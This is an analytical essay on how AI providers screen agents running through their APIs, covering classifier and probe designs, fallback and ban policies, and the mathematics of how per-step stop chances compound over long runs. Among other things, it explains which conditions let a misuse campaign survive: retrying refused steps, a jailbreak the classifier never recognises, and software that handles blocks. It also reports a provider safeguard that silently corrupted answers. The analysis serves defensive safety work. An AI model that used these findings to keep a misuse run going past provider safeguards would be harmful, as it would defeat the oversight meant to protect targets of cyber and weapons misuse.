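# How refusal and detection risk builds up when AI agents are misused through an API

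## How is an AI agent screened when it runs through a provider's API?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work through a task over many rounds. In each round, the software sends the model a description of the task and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with text or a call to a tool, such as one that runs a command, opens a web page or edits a file. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the record, and the rounds continue until the model reports that it has finished or something stops the process. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release their strongest models for download, so customers use them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Every round therefore passes through the provider's systems, where the provider can inspect it, decline it or cut off the account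 that sent it.

Getting an agent to break into a company's network requires these safeguards to fail repeatedly, whereas getting one piece of forbidden information from a model requires only one failure. A break-in involves many small jobs, such as mapping the network, finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next. Writing the exploit alone can take hundreds of turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes ExploitBench, a test that gives a model up to 300 turns per attempt to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Ten parallel attempts can take up to 3,000 turns. Whether a safeguard that occasionally misses a harmful request can still stop such a long operation depends on how the chances of detection combine over many requests, and on what the safeguard does to the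 agent when it catches one.

Companies and researchers use several key terms loosely, so they are defined here. A step is one request from the agent's software to the model and the model's response, including any tool call. A run, which papers often call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. A campaign is a set of runs that serve one harmful aim, often in parallel and over days or weeks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only in a narrow setting or need reworking for each new request. A universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, without that extra effort. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. When it runs on the user's own hardware, no provider handles the requests.

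### One step, from request to review

OpenAI and Anthropic both layer several safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline threat detection and disruption. When an agent requests help with attack code, these safeguards apply in roughly that order.

The first screen is the model itself. Developers train their models to decline certain kinds of work, and a model that declines writes a short explanation instead of the requested code. This is a refusal in the strict sense. The model receives the whole record that the agent's software sends, so it can in principle take earlier steps into account, but it has no other information about the agent's activity. Jailbreaks target this screen by trying to persuade the model to comply. After a refusal, the agent's software can send another request.

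A classifier, a separate program that only judges whether an exchange is harmful, runs alongside the model and can block a response the model would otherwise give. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response, not an error. Its content may be empty, and it includes a label for the policy area: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's private reasoning, or general harms. The classifier can also block a response partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the part already sent.

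Anthropic's software marks both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal with the word "refusal". Anthropic explains in its billing guide for Fable 5 that the two are separate and that a developer can tell them apart by the label. Published "refusal rates" for classifier systems therefore measure how often the classifier blocks, not how reluctant the model itself is.

In a chat window, a person types most of what the model reads, but an agent's record fills up with files, search results and tool output. The classifier checks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, cover all of this material, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. A document the agent opens can therefore trigger a block even when the operator wrote nothing suspicious. Checking more material can catch more misuse, but it also gives harmless agents more ways to trigger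 a block.

As the remaining safeguard, the provider keeps traffic for a time and later searches it for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. From here on, "detection" means that the provider recognises misuse and acts against the account, usually by banning it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy page for its most capable models, explains that the company keeps data because some forms of misuse become detectable only across many requests. This review can draw on far more information than a classifier that judges one exchange. However, the harmful step is often complete before the provider acts, and a fast enough campaign may already have achieved its goal.

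These layers can affect each other. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those that could serve attack or defence) from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Suspicion from earlier traffic can thus make refusal more likely at the next step, which complicates any estimate that treats each step as an independent trial.

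### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic has published the design of one classifier system in some detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which an input classifier checked the prompt and an output classifier checked the response as the model produced it, without access to the prompt. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals.

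Separate input and output classifiers had two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in pieces through harmless material, which the input classifier then passed. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It assesses the prompt first, then the response as the model generates it, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. It judges each batch in the context of the conversation, which makes a disguised answer harder to get through.

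The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model by Anthropic's standards, but running it over every response still took 50% more computing than the old pair. The next design first screened everything with a classifier that needed less computing, then sent about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one. A flag from the first classifier only leads to a second check, so it can be wrong quite often without annoying users. Together with newer models and a better-tuned pipeline, this design cut computing 5.4-fold. The first classifier still processed all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computing.

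The final system gets rid of that cost by using a linear probe. As a model generates text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold the intermediate results of the computation. The model has to compute them anyway. The probe strings together the activations from all layers at token *t* into one vector ψ(t), multiplies it by learned weights *W* and adds a constant *b*:

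z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

The result is a logit, a score that a standard function turns into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation this takes with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

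Training the probe is less simple than the formula, because the label belongs to the exchange as a whole while the probe has to give a verdict at every token, before the rest exists. Take two responses that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other does not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% verdict all through the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the score over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm (in live use a running average takes over, since it needs less storage). They also weight each token's contribution to the training loss:

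w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

Here z̄ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the scored tokens *s* in the exchange, and τ is a constant set to 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so training does not penalize it for giving low scores during a harmless opening. If the probe confidently scores a token as harmful in a harmless exchange, that token gets a heavy weight and so a heavy penalty. This asymmetry is deliberate, because in live use a single flag cuts off the rest of the exchange.

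When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In an invented example, a probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score. Cunningham and colleagues kept both scores instead of relying on the classifier, the stronger model, because the two tend to go wrong on different exchanges. The probe and classifier agree less in how they rank jailbreak attempts than two external classifiers do. On a stored set of jailbreaks, the combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and equal weights were close to the best choice.

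Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs on cost and on the share of real traffic they refuse:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

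The drop from 150 to 3.5 is a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the baseline exchange classifier. Anthropic says this screening adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

The 0.05% refusal rate needs context before it is used in a calculation about agents. It comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live traffic in the background, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been blocked. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the rate as covering harmless queries, but the paper counts all production queries, so a few of the refusals may have been correct. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had found. The drop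 is about a third when measured against the table's newer figure for the older design, and the two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The more important limit for an agent that attacks computer networks is that these classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and aren't designed to detect an ordinary network intrusion. Testers in the red-team trials spent over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the trials used eight questions about such weapons and no long agent tasks.

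### The design of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic extended the two-stage design to cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use with the relevant safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic, Fable's new classifiers cover four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), and work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. They supplement the narrower weapons classifiers on all its recent frontier models. For cybersecurity, a probe on the internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained language model, and the decision then depends on both. Anthropic weighted the training data towards longer agentic tasks because, it says, these make widespread abuse possible.

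The response to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request falls back to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. Some other Claude interfaces do the same and don't let the customer turn the fallback off. On the raw API, the request fails by default, and the reason is included. Developers who want a fallback there must write the retry themselves or have Anthropic's servers handle it.

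If they choose the server-side option, one flag can affect many later steps. Anthropic records which model ended up serving a conversation and sends its later requests straight to that model for about an hour, to avoid repeating attempts that would predictably fail. It describes this routing as best-effort, and Fable may be used again at any time. Still, if an agent's fifteenth step looks like an attack, the weaker model may also handle its sixteenth and fortieth, whether or not those steps would have raised suspicion by themselves.

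Anthropic said at the launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Up to one session in twenty therefore did, compared with a refusal rate of one query in two thousand. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session holds many queries and Fable's classifiers cover far more ground. Still, much of the difference was probably due to a choice, since Anthropic writes that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner.

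Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, so that trying to get round its safeguards at scale costs more. As of September 2026, it does this for biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, the categories in which it measures few false positives (harmless steps or runs that a safeguard wrongly stops). It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. This suggests that the cyber classifier was the least precise and was still stopping a fair number of innocent users.

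On ExploitBench, where the stated task is to build an exploit, Anthropic found that Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. That is a strong detection rate, but it also shows that a safeguard can let through a couple of dozen steps of a plainly offensive task before flagging it. Many of those early steps were presumably ordinary programming, such as reading and compiling source code, and gave the classifier little to flag.

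At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards silently intervened in work on frontier AI development, affecting about 0.03% of traffic by Anthropic's estimate. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that corrupts its answers without telling the user, and soon afterwards reported that Anthropic had withdrawn the policy after researchers protested. A visible fallback replaced it within days. The episode shows that a provider can also degrade a run without the operator knowing, which would not appear in a count of refusals.

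Anthropic also keeps prompts and responses for its most capable models for at least 30 days, both on its own platform and on those of cloud partners. By default, automated systems search them for harmful content. Anthropic then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Since June, it has relaxed this rule somewhat by letting eligible organisations use the Fable models for internal applications with no retention. This option is temporary, until customers can hold the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. The real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement still apply to these organisations, but Anthropic presumably cannot search their past traffic.

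The classifiers have also become more selective. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same percentage for biology, perhaps for the same change, and said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8.

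If the two cuts in cyber interventions applied to the same users, about a sixth of the June level would remain, but the figures come from different counts, so multiplying them may not be accurate. Anthropic says the safeguards of Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1. The fall in blocks cannot confirm this, because it does not show how many of the blocks that no longer occur had stopped harmless work.

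### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's screening now has similar components to Anthropic's. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse, which use the model's internal state, as Anthropic's probe does. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. OpenAI reports from its own tests that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over longer trajectories. It also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. That monitor is meant to catch the model going beyond what its user asked for, so it should not be counted as a check on the user, even though it covers the same steps.

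The larger difference is what happens after a flag. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the documentation for API customers, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model when suspicious cyber activity in a customer's traffic exceeds certain thresholds. Requests then return an error. If a business customer gives each of its end users an identifier, OpenAI can block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. The restriction appears to last seven days unless an appeal succeeds. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it also stops individual requests as they come in, sometimes partway through a response, presumably because there is no stored record to review later.

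An agent that triggers Anthropic's cyber classifier loses a response or continues with a weaker model, while one that crosses OpenAI's threshold can lose all access for a week. A threshold on accumulated activity is more lenient on single suspicious steps but harsher on a run that keeps producing them.

Both companies also decide in advance who gets the least restricted versions. Anthropic runs verification programmes for Mythos, and OpenAI has a reviewed scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Google also puts the most cyber-capable configurations of Gemini 3.8 Flash behind a separate access tier, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group. That tier determines who may start a run with those configurations, but it doesn't show how Google screens the individual steps of other users' runs.

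### What is left of the run

A refusal sets the agent back one step, but the account stays open and the software can send the same request again or a different one. A block on the raw API has much the same effect on the run, but it comes from a system outside the model, so a prompt that gets the model to comply may still be blocked. On Anthropic's API, the blocked request also counts against the customer's rate limits, which slows down an agent that keeps trying.

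With a fallback, the run continues on a weaker model. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age (*Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*) that when he tried Fable 5 on authorised, multi-step exploitation work, it handed every turn to Opus 4.8. How much capability a misuser loses this way depends on the task. Opus 4.8 reached on average about half as many of ExploitBench's milestones as the unguarded Mythos 5. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, which tests reproducing known flaws from a description. Anthropic measured 78.1% for Opus 4.8 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, so an agent that only needs to reproduce known flaws would lose little.

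A ban ends every run under the account, including parallel runs that had not yet looked suspicious. OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of access does the same for a week. The campaign can resume through the API only when its operator finds another way to get access. A published rate of "refusals" therefore cannot be used directly to calculate how long a run survives, because an agent may keep working after fifty refusals but a single ban would stop it.

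## How do small chances of being stopped add up over a long run?

### Where the argument comes from

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies on the idea that a long project gives the provider many chances to stop it. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the tier of Anthropic's safety policy for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumed that such a person would need persistent guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. A single answer that slipped past the safeguards would then be of little use. The person would need a universal jailbreak that lasted as long as the project, so a defence against them doesn't have to stop every query.

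A public challenge run by Anthropic gave some evidence that getting many answers is much harder than getting one. Participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. That is equivalent to about 47% of the remaining participants dropping out at each of the seven later questions. Some presumably lost interest, so the figure reflects patience as well as the strength of the classifiers.

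A long project also gives Anthropic time to find a jailbreak and repair the classifiers. Anthropic wrote that it can often make such repairs within one to ten days. It expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Someone who relied on them for a two-month project would repeatedly lose access to the model's help.

Anthropic was less certain about the assumption itself. A novice might quickly get a useful plan from the model and then spend weeks carrying it out alone. Anthropic provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis and acknowledged that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

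All of this concerns a model advising a person. When an agent does the work itself, there are hundreds or thousands of exchanges instead of dozens, which gives the safeguards more chances to stop it. But an agent may get through them in hours, so a fix that takes several days can come too late. Trying again also takes much less effort. In the challenge, even people who already had seven answers needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth, whereas an agent's software can resend a request in seconds.

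### The simplest model

Suppose that every step has the same stop chance *h*, regardless of what came before, and that a stop ends the run for good. The run gets past the first step with probability 1 − h and past the first two with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h). Its chance of surviving *n* steps is

S(n) = (1 − h)^n

| Stop chance per step | Survives 10 steps | Survives 100 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Half-life |
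|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 14 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When *h* is small, S(n) is close to e^(−hn), so survival depends almost entirely on the product *hn*. 37% appears twice because 100 steps at 1% and 1,000 steps at 0.1% both give a product of 1.

The half-life is the number of steps at which half of all runs have ended. Setting (1 − h)^n equal to one half and solving for *n* gives

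n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) ≈ 0.69 / h

If an agent has a 1% chance of being stopped at each step, the half-life of a run is 69 steps, meaning that about half of runs are stopped by then. The average run lasts longer, about 100 steps, because a few runs go on for a long time. An agent that has already survived 500 steps still has an even chance of surviving another 69, because this model assumes that the chance of being stopped is the same at every step.

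The same equation shows how low *h* must be for a misuser to finish a long run. For an even chance of finishing 1,000 steps, *h* can be no more than about 0.07%, or one stop in roughly 1,400 steps. For a 90% chance, it can be no more than about 0.01%. A safeguard that stops only 0.1% of steps would end nearly two thirds of 1,000-step runs.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for how an agent's own mistakes limit the length of the tasks it can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task the agent can complete with probability *s* is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The paper argues from this that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. Small reductions in the chance of being stopped by safeguards have the same effect. Halving that chance from 1% to 0.5% per step doubles the half-life to 138 steps,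 although a test on single requests might barely detect the difference.

In Anthropic's ExploitBench result, a flag came after 27 turns on average, which gives a rough idea of a realistic flag chance per turn for openly offensive work. If that chance is constant, it is about 4% per turn, with a half-life of about 18 turns. Practically no attempt would then get through all 300 permitted turns without a flag, yet three of the 410 attempts did not draw one. Those three may have ended early, or they may have been less likely to be flagged than the others, a difference the formula doesn't allow for. A run may also continue after a flag, so a flag isn't necessarily a stop in the formula's sense.

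### When the agent can try again

The formula fits a ban better than a refusal, because the agent's software can usually retry a refused request. If the model refuses each attempt independently with probability *r*, and a refusal has no other consequence, each step takes 1/(1 − r) attempts on average.

If the model refuses 20% of attempts and each refused step is retried until it succeeds, a step takes 1.25 attempts on average. A run of 1,000 steps then needs about 1,250 calls, with a standard deviation of about 18, and about 250 of those calls end in a refusal. Every run eventually finishes. If each refusal were final, only about one run in ten would get past the first ten steps. With retries, the number of refusals grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the chance of finishing stays the same.

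Assuming that each retry has an independent chance of success can overstate the misuser's odds, because the model may refuse some steps every time. Where the assumption holds, a high refusal rate slows an agent down but doesn't stop it.

A small risk of a ban changes this. Let each refusal carry a probability *b* that the provider bans the account. Each attempt now has three possible outcomes: the step succeeds, the model refuses and the agent tries again, or the model refuses and the provider bans the account. The chance that success comes before a ban is

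(1 − r) / (1 − r + r × b)

With r = 20% and b = 1%, the chance of surviving each step is 0.8/0.802, or about 99.75%. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 8%. This can also be estimated from the number of refusals. The run has about 250 refusals and a 99% chance of surviving each one, and 0.99^250 is also about 8%.

| Share of attempts refused | Calls for 1,000 steps | Finishes, no bans | Finishes, 0.1% ban chance per refusal | Finishes, 1% ban chance per refusal |
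|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,053 | 100% | 95% | 59% |
| 20% | 1,250 | 100% | 78% | 8% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 100% | 37% | 0.005% |

Without bans, raising the refusal rate from 5% to 50% only about doubles the cost of the run. If each refusal carries a 1% chance of a ban, the same increase cuts the agent's chance of finishing the run from more than half to almost zero. Small chances of being stopped therefore compound in the provider's favor only if a stop is final or leaves a record that someone acts on. A company that trains its model to refuse more often but never reviews the refusals gets little protection against a persistent agent.

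OpenAI's threshold on suspicious activity is one way to act on such a trace. Unlike a random 1% chance of being stopped, it cuts off a run's access when the run crosses the threshold and not before.

Providers can't simply make every stop final, because false positives also add up over a long run. If the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers applied independently to each step of a harmless agent, a 1,000-step run would have a 39% chance of at least one block. Banning accounts after one block would cut off many legitimate customers with long-running agents. A high chance of a ban after each refusal is workable only if the provider's review separates misuse from false alarms well, so the quality of that review may matter more than raising the refusal rate by a few percentage points.

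Some blocks end a run only because the agent's software can't handle them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others on ordinary research questions. In 26 of them (45%), a provider's content filter crashed the directing agent, and the software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The collection contains only failed runs, so 45% isn't the share of all runs that such a filter would end. A provider can't rely on these crashes to stop misuse, because a misuser can use software that handles blocks properly.

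### The same mathematics for ordinary errors

Agents also fail when no safeguard stops them, and there is far more public data on these failures than on bans. Much of it comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how often agents succeed at tasks of known length, defined as the time a skilled person needs. METR reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

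In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation for these results, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in the formula above, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The failure rate would be constant if a task were a chain of many small subtasks, each with its own chance of failure, and the agent had to get every one right.

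Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data at the time, METR had measured these lengths as 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the measurements. He also found that his curve, with one adjustable number per AI model, fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve with two.

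Ord claimed only that the constant rate was approximately right on one set of tasks. He also noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would then imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Ord measures task length in minutes of human work, but the chance of being stopped applies to each step, and an agent may take one step or twenty to do a minute of human work. The assumption that one failure ends a run also fits detection better than it fits the errors Ord was explaining, because an agent that notices its own error can go back and correct it, but it can't undo a ban.

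### How well has the constant rate held up?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last, gives the chance of success at length *t* as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. If *k* = 1, the failure rate is constant and the model reduces to Ord's. The rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every AI model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

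In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because every model's k was significantly below 1. At a constant rate, an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 93% of six-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. With k = 0.6, it succeeds on 84% and 20%. Ord's original model therefore overestimated success on short tasks and underestimated it on long ones.

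But the data didn't clearly favour the Weibull curve over METR's own. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven of the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested about a dozen alternatives by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A version of METR's logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, with the Weibull among several close behind. The curves agree around the 50% horizon, where most of the information is, and diverge at the extremes. Ord noted that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under METR's curve.

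Reading any of these curves as the history of a run is also a problem, because each point comes from different tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the agent fails the hard ones early, so later failures are mostly on easier tasks. The combined failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it can fully account for the falling rates. Every Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant rates, and so could METR's curve when its slope is shallow enough.

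Zhao then looked for the missing information in repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version. If the rate rises during a task, the two one-hour successes are more likely than the single two-hour success. Comparing how often pairs of attempts both succeed with how often single attempts succeed at other lengths therefore gives some indication of whether the rate rises or falls.

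None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Zhao also has to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which these data can't confirm. If long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, the rate would seem to rise even if it stayed constant during each run.

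Several experiments that count individual steps found that agents get worse as they go on. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum and gave them all the information they needed to do it. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without reasoning beforehand, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. This effect was largely absent in models that reason before answering.

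In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly older or smaller models on artificial tasks, for 10,664 runs in total. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant rate of decay described the fall in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last, so the rate wasn't constant within those runs. Mittal's forecast of 42% success at eight steps also doesn't follow from the average accuracy of 61%, since 0.61^8 is about 2%. The higher figure presumably comes from averaging over models and tasks of very unequal reliability.

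The type of work matters too. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours. Between the shortest and longest groups of tasks, the average share of a task that the agents completed fell from 90% to 44% on software engineering but only from 74% to 71% on document processing, so no single failure rate per minute of human work could describe both.

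*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports one case in which the error rate per step stayed nearly constant as the task grew longer. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time, and the researchers lengthened it by adding disks. Each step is much like the last and has a known correct answer, which isn't true of a network intrusion. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding the textbook picture and concludes that real curves depart from it in both directions.

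Whether the chance of being stopped rises or falls during a run greatly affects how likely a long run is to get past safeguards. A run with a half-life of 69 steps has a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 steps if its stop chance is constant. If survival instead followed a Weibull curve with the same half-life and k = 0.6, meaning the stop chance falls as the run continues, the chance would be about 3%, over 700 times as high. So a provider that knows only its safeguards' half-life can't tell how many of the longest runs will get through.

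## When is simple multiplication the wrong model?

The formula (1 − h)^n is correct if every run faces the same chance of being stopped, that chance stays the same from step to step, and a stop ends the misuse for good. Misuse through an API can break any of these conditions. Most of the resulting errors make long campaigns look harder than they are, but some make them look easier.

### Runs that were never at risk

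Suppose 90% of misuse runs use a jailbreak that the safeguards can't recognise, so they are never stopped. The other 10% face a 10% chance of being stopped at every step. The average chance of being stopped at the first step is then 1%, and simple multiplication predicts that 37% of runs will survive 100 steps. The true figure is 90%, because the safeguards stop nearly all the vulnerable runs within a few dozen steps and never stop the rest. Over 1,000 steps, simple multiplication predicts 0.004%, while the true figure is still 90%.

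Differences between runs always push the error in this direction. Let *p* be a run's chance of getting past one step, fixed for that run but different from one run to another. The share of runs that survive *n* steps is the average of p^n, which statisticians write as E[p^n]. The formula instead raises the average *p* to the nth power, and for any *n* of 1 or more

E[p^n] ≥ (E[p])^n

Beyond the first step, the formula matches true survival only if every run has the same per-step survival probability, *p*. In the example, *p* is 1 for nine runs in ten and 0.9 for the tenth. After two steps, true survival is 98.10% and the formula gives 98.01%. After 100 steps, almost none of the runs with *p* = 0.9 survive but all the others do, so true survival is about 90%, while the formula gives about 37%.

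*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) applies the same inequality to repeated attempts at a whole task and uses the size of the gap to test for hidden correlation. It also notes that shared variation lowers the chance of at least one success, which matters to a misuser who starts many runs in parallel. If each of ten runs has a 10% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one finishes is 65% when the runs are independent, but 10% when they all depend on the same jailbreak and succeed or fail together.

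Some misuse runs could well face a much higher risk at every step than others, because a classifier's parameters don't change between requests. If a jailbreak works because the classifier fails to recognise a certain kind of disguise, a disguise that worked at step 5 will probably work at step 6 and at step 600. The main uncertainty is whether the misuser has found such a weakness, and the first few steps largely settle that. One of the four scales in Anthropic's draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks is breadth, the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which a technique works. The framework includes breadth partly because a broader technique is more likely to work on every step of a harm that needs several.

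The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This is looser than the definition used here. If each of 30 such requests had an independent 75% chance of success, all 30 would succeed about 0.02% of the time. More plausibly, the jailbreak fails on much the same quarter of requests each time. Whether a campaign succeeds would then depend on whether it needs any of those requests.

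A jailbreak that keeps working also spreads the effort of finding it over many steps. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. But a misuser who spends 7 hours finding a jailbreak and then completes 1,000 steps with it has spent only about 25 seconds per step on finding it.

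The runs most likely to be stopped tend to drop out first, so the average chance of being stopped falls among those that remain. The same selection can make agents' failure rates seem to fall on longer tasks. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. This may be because individuals reform with time, or only because those still free are increasingly the ones who were never likely to reoffend.

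In the 90/10 example, only 1.3% of the runs still going after 20 steps can be stopped, and the average chance of being stopped at each step has fallen from 1% to 0.13%. A provider might conclude from these figures that misusers learn to avoid the safeguards as they go. It might then work on updating its classifiers faster, when the real problem is a jailbreak that the classifiers never detected.

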